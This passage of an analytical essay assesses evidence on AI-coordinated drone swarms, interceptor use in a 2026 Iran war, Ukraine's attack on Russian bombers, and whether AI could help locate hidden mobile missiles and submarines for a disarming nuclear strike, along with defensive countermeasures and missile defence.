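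Outside observers are more cautious than the makers. RUSI judged in 2026 that swarms had appeared in live-fire trials but that nobody had used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the chips, experiments and battlefield data existed but had not yet produced a swarm. A large drone attack isn't necessarily a swarm. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow stretch of front. Swarming software may have helped, but several hundred pilots, or fewer flying in shifts, could have led to much the same reports. The first claimed combat use of a swarm, by Israel in Gaza in 2021, is also hard to classify because it remains unclear how the drones communicated.

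American evidence comes mainly from a test in a programme called Swarm Forge, shown in a video that the Pentagon chose to film and release in January 2026. According to CHIP.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a Polish report, one operator supervised three small drones with live explosives as they attacked three separate targets. The operator gave general orders, and Nemyx, software from the company Auterion, flew the drones. Auterion's chief executive says that if the swarm loses a drone, another automatically takes over its target, but the test cannot show this because no drone needed replacing.

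In 2026 the United States attacked Iran with a cheap long-range drone copied from Iran's own Shahed-136, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). *Last Rounds?*, a munitions study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives its price as $35,000, its range as roughly 500 miles and its warhead as 40 pounds. American forces had too few to match Iranian or Russian salvos. Software such as Hivemind, which the American company Shield AI sells for flying groups of aircraft, could turn drones like LUCAS into a swarm. CSIS's account of the war describes LUCAS as cheap and long-range but does not mention the drones coordinating in flight.

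Outsiders have seen more of the British work. Janes, a defence publication, photographed pilots standing by at a test of eight drones in April 2026. According to UNIAN's *Перша країна світу випробувала повністю автономний рій дронів*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, the drones took off by themselves and searched a Welsh valley for mock-ups of a tank and armoured personnel carriers, with two scouts flying ahead of the rest. When they found the vehicles, an operator confirmed the attack, and one drone carried out a simulated strike while the others kept searching. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says that the army has since spent eight weeks experimenting with an eight-drone system. These trials show that the division of labour works, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work under radio jamming and enemy fire.

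A joint trial by Australia, Britain and the United States in June 2026 was simpler still. A soldier quoted in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) called the software "pretty simple". It split a search area among the drones, which scanned their shares and sent back pictures. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, says the trial used up to six drones. Getting the three countries' machines to exchange data may have been harder. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the British project lead compares this to finding a common language.

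Claims about China mostly concern how many drones it can carry and produce. The Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that China displayed in 2024, can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles. It could deliver a swarm if the smaller drones can coordinate. In a 2022 Chinese test, drones navigated a bamboo forest together, but The Cipher Brief notes that the bamboo was the only obstacle. RUSI adds that some visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan draw on light shows. China's manufacturing lead is better established. It makes about 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and Bendett can imagine it sending 10,000 medium-range drones at an American carrier group early in a war over Taiwan. An attack of that size could be dangerous even if the drones didn't coordinate at all.

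The Pentagon is trying to build software that would let one person direct many kinds of vehicle. In January, its Defense Innovation Unit opened a $100 million competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, companies go through increasingly difficult rounds with live testing, and those that fail a round drop out. The department says it will publish results when the competition ends. The orchestrator connects a person to a fleet, but the vehicles' ability to reorganise themselves after losses depends on other software and on whether they can still communicate with each other.

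### What the Iran war showed about saturation

The largest recent test of mass drone attack against modern air defences began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. It launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) took about half of the strikes on the Gulf, according to the Gulf countries' figures, and at first published detailed numbers. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the UAE's defence ministry detected 209 drones on the first day and said it had intercepted 195, or 93 per cent. Some of the other 14 fell in the sea. By 3 March the ministry had detected 812 drones (Binnie, 2026). The Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University, also using official figures, gives totals of 2,256 drones and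 537 ballistic missiles intercepted before the ceasefire of 8 April.

A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can engage at once. The published figures indicate that Iran did not achieve this, because the share of drones shot down did not fall on the days of the heaviest attacks. NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9* finds the lowest rate, about 88 per cent, on 9 and 10 March, when Iran was sending fewer than 30 weapons a day, down from more than 130. One possible reason is that small groups are harder to detect than large ones. Larger attacks still did more damage because more drones got through. Fourteen did so on the first day alone, compared with about four a day on 9 and 10 March (12 per cent of 30).

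These figures deserve some suspicion because they come from a government with an interest in looking well defended, and it stopped publishing interception rates after 11 March. An expert in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) suggests it stopped for operational security. That would be sensible, but worsening interception rates would also explain it.

Iran may have hoped to use up the defenders' missiles over weeks instead of overwhelming them in minutes. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center thought this strategy made sense for Iran, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times as *Iran's missile math*. The reason is that Iran's drones cost far less than the interceptors used against them. A Shahed drone costs about $20,000 according to Bloomberg, or $35,000 according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. A Patriot interceptor costs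 about $4 million, and an interceptor for THAAD, the American system for stopping ballistic missiles at high altitude, about $12 million. At $35,000 a drone, one Patriot interceptor costs as much as 114 drones and one THAAD interceptor as much as 343.

CSIS says that, except in rare cases, American forces did not fire their most expensive interceptors at cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so early on. The Americans mostly used guns on helicopters and aircraft, along with air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each. Firing one Patriot at each of the 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war would have cost $8 billion, while the drones, at $35,000 each, cost $70 million. It would also have used up 2,000 interceptors, when the Americans had about 2,330 before the war. Firing a $1 million missile at a $35,000 drone is still a bad trade over a long war, but it costs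 about a quarter of what headlines assumed and leaves the Patriots for the ballistic missiles that little else can stop.

American interceptor stocks fell sharply during the Iran war. In late July, CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained, roughly a third of the pre-war number, along with 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relays a CNN report that the United States had used nearly 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors and half its Patriots. The two estimates differ even on which stock had fallen further. The true numbers are secret, and CSIS's own estimate of the pre-war THAAD stock rose from 360 in April to 452 in July.

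CSIS's evidence points mainly to ballistic missiles as the cause of the interceptor shortage, though The Week blames waves of drone attacks. THAAD is designed to stop ballistic missiles, and CSIS says there is no good substitute for Patriot against them. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If defenders fired two interceptors at each of the 537 ballistic missiles that the UAE shot down, they used more than 1,000 on those alone, some from the UAE's own stocks. Drones may have added to the strain by drawing some early Patriot fire in the Gulf and by keeping aircraft and crews busy, but the price comparison alone would lead readers to overestimate how many interceptors were used on them.

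The shortage of interceptors matters more for peace between major powers than its cause does. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, CSIS expects Patriot and THAAD stocks to take three or more years to recover, and considers them too small for a war with China even before the fighting. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that commanders may have to take more risks when choosing which missiles to intercept. He finds that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American and allied operations.

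AI probably played a small part in Iran's campaign. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* identifies one-way drones of the Shahed family as the main weapons of the first week. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so the campaign mostly showed what large numbers of cheap drones can do. This may have changed later in the war. Binnie reports that in May the commander of American forces in the region told the Senate that the days of $35,000 drones were over. More expensive drones might have better software, or they might only have bigger engines and warheads.

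Coordination may have made the same number of drones more effective. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones when planners lack software to manage them. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security says a capable swarm could detect air defences, send some drones to draw their fire, and pass the rest through the gap. Iran's drones could follow such a plan only if people worked it out before launch and the defenders behaved as expected. AI coordination could turn such drones from a costly nuisance into a much larger threat, but nobody has yet done this against a defence like the UAE's.

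### How defenders respond

Jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, is the cheapest defence against piloted drones, and it has given armies a strong reason to buy autonomous ones. Auterion says that its drones carry on with their tasks after losing contact with the operator, and a drone that recognises its own target does not need a video link to a pilot for the last stretch of its flight. Russia found a way around jamming without AI by using drones that trail a very thin fibre-optic cable for miles, which radio jamming cannot affect. Swarms are more vulnerable to jamming than single drones because they depend on links between the drones as well as to the operator.

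Guns and rockets can make it cheaper to shoot down drones. The American C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx gun, protects single sites well, though falling shells limit its use near homes. Guided rockets fired from aircraft cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, not counting the flight, according to Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*. At $25,000 each, 2,000 rockets would cost $50 million, less than the 2,000 drones. The United States didn't have enough cheap interceptors when the war began. AI also helps defenders. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* describes a low-cost turret called Edda.

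Interceptor drones are another cheap defence. Ukraine has developed its own, partly because up to a thousand Shaheds and Russian copies can arrive in one night, according to The Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD*. American versions include the Coyote and the Roadrunner, which destroy a drone by crashing into it. As with the warship's interceptors in the scaling formulas, the defender still needs more of them as the number of attacking drones grows, but they are affordable in those numbers.

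Microwave weapons might avoid this problem, because one pulse can disable many drones at once. In August 2025 an American system called Leonidas brought down 49 quadcopters in a test in Indiana. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports a similar British success, based on the government's account. Pettyjohn sees microwaves as the one emerging technology that might stop a true swarm, but describes them as a last layer of defence. They need a lot of energy, have a very short range and can damage the electronics of the forces they protect. Other weapons would still have to thin out the attack first.

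Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defensive swarms might eventually make large numbers of drones an advantage for the defender. The American company Lockheed Martin says it tested a defensive swarm in September 2026. According to Mediafax, the swarm's drones form a three-dimensional barrier, shift as the attackers change course and keep formation when some lose contact. So far this is only the company's account of its own demonstration.

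The large numbers of small drones over Ukraine have so far helped whichever side is defending. The Straits Times suggests that swarms could reverse this by letting an attacker concentrate firepower quickly on one spot. Both effects are plausible, but the advantage to defenders has been seen in several years of fighting, while the evidence for an advantage to attackers comes from trials with fewer than 30 drones.

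### The attack on Russia's bombers

The drone attack most relevant to nuclear war was Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service had hidden small drones in wooden cabins on lorries and moved them close to air bases deep inside Russia, some thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and the drones flew out at parked aircraft. RUSI puts the number of drones at 117. The targets included nuclear-capable strategic bombers and A-50 aircraft, which use radar to watch for threats and direct other planes.

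Accounts of the AI involved differ in emphasis. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" and the drones partly autonomous, with machine vision and open-source autopilot software. The Cipher Brief says the attack relied heavily on human direction and did not use the kind of AI that would let a group of drones make its own decisions. Both can be right, since software can steady a drone and help it hold its course while a person chooses the target. The attack succeeded mainly because of surprise, smuggling and cheap drones. Without machine vision, the pilots would probably have hit fewer aircraft, especially where the connection failed, but large bombers parked in the open at well-known bases are about the easiest targets for a drone pilot to hit.

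Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed, and Russian officials said the damaged aircraft would be repaired. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds some of these bombers. Russia called the attack terrorism but did not use nuclear weapons in response. Within a week, it launched heavy missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian cities, much like those it had carried out before.

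So a nuclear power can lose part of its nuclear-capable force to a non-nuclear attack and still keep its response conventional. This is evidence against the view, which hardly anyone holds, that any successful attack on such forces leads straight to nuclear war. But one case is little evidence against the weaker view that such attacks sometimes do. If each attack had a one in ten chance of causing nuclear war, there would still be a nine in ten chance that the first one didn't.

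The attack also carried an unusually low risk of nuclear escalation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow, and there was little basis for the mutual fear of a first strike in the earlier example of two states in a crisis. The attack did not touch Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia kept its second-strike capability. Russia had also been using the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious non-nuclear reason to attack them.

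Most of this reassurance would disappear if the attacker were a major power. If American drones destroyed Chinese bombers during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether the United States, which is able to attack their missiles, would do so next. Chinese drones over an American bomber base would raise the same question in Washington. The reaction could be quite different from Russia's in 2025 even if the physical damage were identical.

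The attack does show that cheap drones can reach nuclear-capable aircraft far from any front, if someone can get them close. Governments can protect the aircraft with shelters, guards and guns, or by moving them around. The missiles that matter most for retaliation are harder to destroy. A small drone's warhead would barely damage the thick concrete over a silo, and an attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers before striking them.

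## Finding and destroying hidden nuclear forces

Mobile launchers and submarines survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are, or can't track them for long enough to hit them. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) credits concealment with guaranteeing their survival so far. Both are easy to destroy once found. A launcher is a large truck carrying a missile, and *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can sink a modern submarine from more than three kilometres away. AI could help an attacker find these weapons because the search often involves picking out a faint sign from more data than people can look through.

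Russia and China hide missiles on trucks and at sea. The United States has no mobile launchers on land and hides its missiles on submarines. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their truck launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime and send them out only when tension rises. The launchers are therefore most exposed at the start of a crisis, which gives an attacker a reason to act before they leave.

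### Missile trucks

Once outside its garrison, a mobile missile launcher can park in a tunnel or under a bridge, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said he thought the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can review. It also has many images of the launchers, some from parades through Beijing, which it could use to train software to search the backlog. He regards this kind of sorting as a proven use of AI.

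Sorting alone still produces many false leads. Suppose a state has 150 launchers on the roads among 100,000 other vehicles of similar size, and software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It would flag about 142 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one flagged vehicle in eight would be a launcher.

If analysts add a radio receiver with the same error rates as the camera and keep only the vehicles that both sensors flag, the number of ordinary trucks on the list falls from 1,000 to about 10. This reduction is the main advantage of combining radar, photographs and signals. But the list now contains only about 135 launchers, because each sensor misses some that the other catches. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a good decoy would fool both.

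Much of the hardware for tracking mobile launchers already exists. Pimpale notes that commercial radar satellites, which can see through cloud, can now image moving objects the size of a truck, and that an older American radar aircraft could tell tanks from trucks. He estimates that radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, which leaves a launcher time to drive between shelters. The United States plans to begin launching satellites in 2028 to provide continuous coverage. Pimpale thinks a country could build a constellation today that follows trucks across a whole rival state, without any lead in AI. He expects AI would mainly speed up manufacturing and help match images from different satellites.

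Predicting where a launcher will go is more speculative. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a launcher rarely travels alone. Guards need their own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead crew apart from the missile crew for safety, so the groups must communicate. Software might learn what these communications look like before a launcher leaves its garrison, and which roads the launcher usually takes. American officials worry about the same weakness on their own side. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, on the risk of enemies "finding us because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

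Doubts about continuous tracking long predate the current AI boom. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined China's DF-31 launchers and a constellation of radar satellites that the United States was then proposing. Li concluded that the launchers might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large, but he questioned whether the satellites could track them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Satellites have improved a lot since then, but simple countermeasures are still the main objection to claims that continuous tracking is possible.

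### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

The United States tracked Soviet submarines well during the Cold War, without modern AI. In the 1960s and 1970s the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of America, and the US Navy had laid lines of underwater microphones there. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union keep its submarines in defended waters near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet who believed he knew where every Soviet missile submarine in his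 area was. Winter-Levy thinks the United States still never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

That advantage has probably gone, because submarines have become quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that in a crisis the United States could not be highly certain of finding even China's missile submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

AI could help restore some of the lost ability to detect submarines by picking weaker sounds out of the noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, an article in *International Security*, Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found a real improvement only from using AI to process what passive microphones pick up. He considers this gain incremental and sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive now.

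Other sensors have narrower uses. Satellite radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake at the surface, but works best when the submarine is shallow or moving fast. Lasers can reach submarines within about 200 metres of the surface but cannot penetrate cloud or sea ice. Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull. Pimpale gives conventional ones a range of a few hundred metres, and mentions a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 with a range of about six kilometres. All of these sensors would probably have to work together, and combining them is hard because each gives only occasional, uncertain readings.

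One proposal for finding submarines is to put sensors on many cheap underwater drones. The number needed depends heavily on where the submarines are. A drone that can detect submarines up to six kilometres away covers about 113 square kilometres. An attacker would need about 230,000 such drones, ignoring overlaps and breakdowns, to continuously cover 26 million square kilometres, which is only part of the ocean open to American submarines. China keeps its missile submarines in defended waters near its coast. Covering an area the size of the Yellow Sea, roughly 380,000 square kilometres, would take about 3,400 drones, though Chinese ships would be hunting for them.

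A drone could instead wait outside a port and follow a submarine when it leaves, so one drone per submarine might be enough. Crewed attack submarines have done this for decades. A drone would have to do it for weeks without a pilot, on limited power and without revealing itself when it reports its position. The United States is paying for research on such vehicles, but Pimpale himself says that no country today could plausibly find all of another's submarines.

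### Progress at ten times the speed

In the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues imagine, as an illustration and not a forecast, that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, meant to serve until late in the century. Before the last one went on patrol, sensors would be decades ahead of what the submarines' designers planned for.

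A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. A century of progress could still achieve this. If sensitivity doubled every ten years, as it has in the past, it would increase 1,024-fold in a century. The six-kilometre detector would then reach about 60 kilometres, if background noise allowed, and the number of drones needed would fall from 230,000 to 2,300, which a rich country could afford. The weak point is the assumption that AI will speed up this kind of research tenfold. Pruet and colleagues mention efforts to use AI to find better superconductors, which would make such detectors more practical, but report no confirmed breakthrough.

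Their paper is also about general AI systems that could do scientific work, and it explicitly excludes narrow uses such as image recognition. Here, the narrow system is the software that interprets the sensor data. Most of the danger would come from better sensors, whether people or AI invented them.

### What a disarming strike would require

An attacker that wanted to disarm a major nuclear power would have to do four things:

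1. find nearly all of its nuclear weapons;
2. keep track of them until its own weapons arrive;
3. hit them almost simultaneously, before the survivors can fire;
4. accept the risk from whatever it missed.

AI helps most with finding hidden nuclear forces, but the chance of finding and destroying all of them falls quickly as the number of targets rises. If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of destroying all of them is as follows.

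| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 30 launchers | All of 150 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 1 in 7 million |
| 99% | 74% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 86% |

Even a 90 per cent success rate is demanding, because the attacker must find the launcher, track it and hit it. If the three steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about 97 per cent of the time to reach 90 per cent overall, and 99.7 per cent of the time to reach 99 per cent.

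Real failures would not be independent, because a single broken data link or well-designed decoy could spoil many attacks at once. In the extreme case, where all the attacks succeed or fail together, a 90 per cent success rate would mean a nine in ten chance of destroying every launcher and a one in ten chance of destroying none. Complete success would then be much more likely than in the table, but failure would expose the attacker to retaliation from every launcher.

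An attacker has to keep tracking a mobile launcher while its missile is in the air. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. Winter-Levy notes that in most public models the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. If, for illustration, each warhead destroyed launchers over 40 square kilometres, the attacker would need at least 32 warheads for one launcher and 4,800 for 150 launchers.

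Faster weapons and better prediction both reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes. In that time the launcher could move only within an area of 140 square kilometres, which four warheads could cover. If software correctly predicted that the launcher would stay on one road, three warheads would be enough even with a 30-minute flight. Prediction may be where AI would most help an attack on launchers, but there is less evidence that AI works for this than for any other part of the attack.

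Hitting every target at once is largely a problem of organisation. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press published a model of an American surprise attack on Russia, which Pimpale summarises. The model assumed that Russia was on low alert, with its launchers in their garrisons, and the attack still required 2,890 warheads for the fixed targets alone. American submarines, bombers and land-based missiles would all have to prepare without Russia noticing, because an alerted Russia would disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. The attackers could not rehearse the whole operation against the real targets.

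Suppose that a hypothetical state has 200 missiles with one warhead each, 150 on land-based launchers and 50 on submarines at sea. An attack that destroys 90 per cent of the missiles on land and half of those at sea leaves 40, with 15 on land and 25 at sea. Whether to accept the risk from those surviving missiles is a political decision.

Destroying 80 per cent of the arsenal would be an astonishing military success, but the attacker would still face 40 nuclear warheads. Even perfect tracking of the launchers would leave the 25 surviving at sea. Missiles on the same submarine also survive or are lost together. If the original 50 at sea were spread across five submarines, each with an even chance of escaping, the attacker would have only a 3 per cent chance of sinking all five. A real submarine may carry more, as many as 200 warheads.

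According to Winter-Levy, strategists disagree about whether a result like this is worth anything. Most academics think that relative numbers stop mattering once a few warheads can get through, because even those would be catastrophic. Others, whose view has long shaped American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and want to be able to limit the damage.

The earlier threshold for striking first, *F*/*S*, shows what they disagree about. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads, the threshold here is 40/200, so striking pays once the chance of being attacked exceeds 20 per cent. If 40 warheads would do nine-tenths as much harm as 200, it pays only above 90 per cent. AI could lower the number of survivors, but it can't settle how leaders would value the cities they would still lose. (An attacker with missile defences might also hope to intercept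 some of the 40.)

### The argument from a large AI lead

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most direct recent case that these conditions could be met. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost, and that most of what it needs is physically possible. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the aerospace industry's design, software and office work, and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and roads, more accurate missiles, and enough interceptors to shoot down any missiles that survived its strike. A rival still paying the old prices could not afford to match it.

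Greater missile accuracy matters partly because it would make an attack less deadly to civilians. According to Pimpale, a missile landing within about 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a very small nuclear warhead. He thinks this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which leaders might be more willing to accept.

Pimpale's own cost figures make the factor of ten look optimistic. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still pay between a third and a half of their present costs. Cutting costs to a tenth would also require AI to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale replies that much of this is engineering too, and that some parts are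 expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, one device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. But in his longer essay he concedes he is unsure how far AI can help companies move from a working prototype to mass production, where much of the knowledge has never been written down.

His argument relies on speed as well as cost. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could set up a system for tracking submarines in two to four years, while its rival would need five to seven years to field a new submarine, even with very good AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly worry that AI-driven science might find weaknesses faster than the armed forces could fix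 them, because even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. They knew of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility of very fast AI progress seriously, but they expect countries to keep their ability to retaliate if progress is more ordinary. Their main reason is that an attacker must be nearly certain about everything at once, while the defender only has to create doubt. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and nobody could prove it beforehand. Armed forces also take years to test new technology and rewrite their plans, even when the technology arrives suddenly.

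Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that states don't always use the capabilities they have. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that leaders have political and moral reasons to hold back, but weaker evidence of how a leader would act in a crisis if they believed the other side was about to strike.

The two sides partly address different questions. Pimpale asks what a country with a very large lead could build if its rival adapted slowly, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly consider rivals who have time to respond. They agree that a temporary window of vulnerability could open if one country's capabilities improved faster than its rival adapted. Winter-Levy adds that better analysis of data a state already collects would be largely invisible from outside, so the rival might not know it needed to respond. A fleet of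 drones or a new satellite constellation would be much easier to notice.

### How the hiding side can respond

The cheapest ways to hide missile trucks need little technology. Pimpale describes a possible contest in which the defender starts by covering remote roads with metal mesh fine enough to block radar, and lays cloth over it to block cameras. This might take weeks or months. The attacker then builds satellites with lasers to detect exhaust leaking through the mesh. Similar satellites already measure methane, but picking out one truck from orbit would take much more sensitive equipment. The defender responds by sealing the covered roads and filtering the exhaust, or by running the trucks on electricity. The trucks may still survive, but only inside an expensive fixed network like those the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned.

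Decoys exploit the weakness in the sorting software. If the invented state adds 300 fake launchers that both sensors flag as readily as real ones, the attacker's list grows from about 145 vehicles to about 416, only a third of which are real launchers. An attacker with enough weapons for 150 targets would hit about 49 real launchers at most. At sea, a navy can create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

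AI may help with this kind of deception as much as with detection. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 RAND study, who has written that AI could improve military deception enough to offset apparent gains in surveillance. A state could train recognition software on public images, test its decoys against it and keep the ones that fool it. The attacker can't easily check whether its own software is being fooled, because it doesn't know which vehicles on its list are real. Winter-Levy cites Geist's view that some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but is not sure he would go that far himself.

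Decoys and covered roads threaten nobody, but other countermeasures are riskier. Jamming a radar satellite reveals the jammer's position, so the defender needs decoy jammers too. Destroying the satellite would open a gap in coverage that launchers could use to move unseen, but Lalwani calls this provocative and thinks it more likely during a conflict than in peacetime. The other side could easily mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

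If a state builds more weapons, more should survive an attack. If the invented state doubled its arsenal to 400 missiles and the attacker destroyed the same shares, 80 would survive. China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites, and may reach 1,000 by 2030. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but admit that this might set off a destabilising arms race. A rival can't tell whether the new weapons are for retaliation or for a first strike.

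Changes in how crews operate can be dangerous even if the rival does nothing. Winter-Levy's examples are driving launchers faster, reducing communications that an enemy might intercept, and letting more junior officers order a launch. Each makes the force harder to disarm but also makes an accident or unauthorised launch more likely.

A country that launches its missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land, doesn't need to hide them. But its decision to retaliate then depends on sensors that have failed before, and missiles can't be recalled after launch. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was about a minute from calling President Carter about an attack by hundreds of Soviet missiles when he learned by phone that it was a false alarm. Pimpale reports that Russia and China both seem to be moving towards launch on warning, and that China allegedly did so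 partly because it feared an American first strike. A government that adopts the policy because it fears AI-aided tracking takes on the risk of a false alarm even if the tracking would not have worked.

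## Missile defence and the fear of losing the power to retaliate

An attacker that destroys 160 of a rival's 200 missiles might hope to shoot down most of the 40 that remain. Missile defence could therefore make an incomplete first strike look worth trying, even if the same defence would fail against all 200. The most ambitious current plan is the American programme now called Golden Dome. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to defend the whole United States against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China. Software could improve such a defence at several points, most of all in telling real warheads from decoys.

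### From launch to interception

A long-range ballistic missile spends most of its flight coasting. In the boost phase, its motor burns for three to five minutes, or slightly less in a modern solid-fuel missile. The missile then releases its warheads and any decoys, which drift through space together during the midcourse phase. This phase lasts 30 to 45 minutes, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), an article by two physicists for the website War on the Rocks. The terminal phase, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, lasts about 30 seconds.

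The United States now has 44 interceptors, at bases in Alaska and California, designed to stop such missiles in midcourse. An interception would go roughly as follows.

1. Satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust and alert the rest of the system.
2. Radars and satellites measure where each object is, and software joins their readings into one track per object.
3. The system works out which of the objects are warheads.
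4. It assigns interceptors to the warheads, and the crews fire.
5. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which finds its target with an infrared sensor and rams it.

Missile defences must work out which tracks from different sensors belong to the same object, just as drones must when two of them report a truck in nearly the same place. If a radar and a satellite each see ten objects, standard algorithms can quickly find the best of about 3.6 million ways to pair their readings. The objects are also easier to follow than trucks. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, points out that only gravity acts on them in midcourse, so the defence can predict their positions accurately.

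Assigning interceptors is also an old problem, much like the auction in which drones divided up their targets. Both jobs can be done without AI, though AI might do them somewhat better or faster, especially in a large and confusing attack.

Nobody has a reliable method of discrimination, which means telling a real warhead from decoys and debris. There is no air in space to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Machine learning is often good at recognising patterns, so it could look for subtler differences, such as how quickly an object cools or how it tumbles. But the attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon too, so that it looks like a decoy. In the terminal phase the air strips away light decoys, but by then the defence has half a minute left and can protect only a small area.

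Machine learning also needs examples, and a rival has good reason to keep its best decoys secret until a war. American tests do little to supply those examples. Lamb and Grego describe the tests as few and scripted, without sophisticated decoys or attacks on the system's sensors. Even if engineers built software that could pick out Russian warheads, they would have trouble proving it to their president, and Russia would have just as much trouble ruling out that the software worked.

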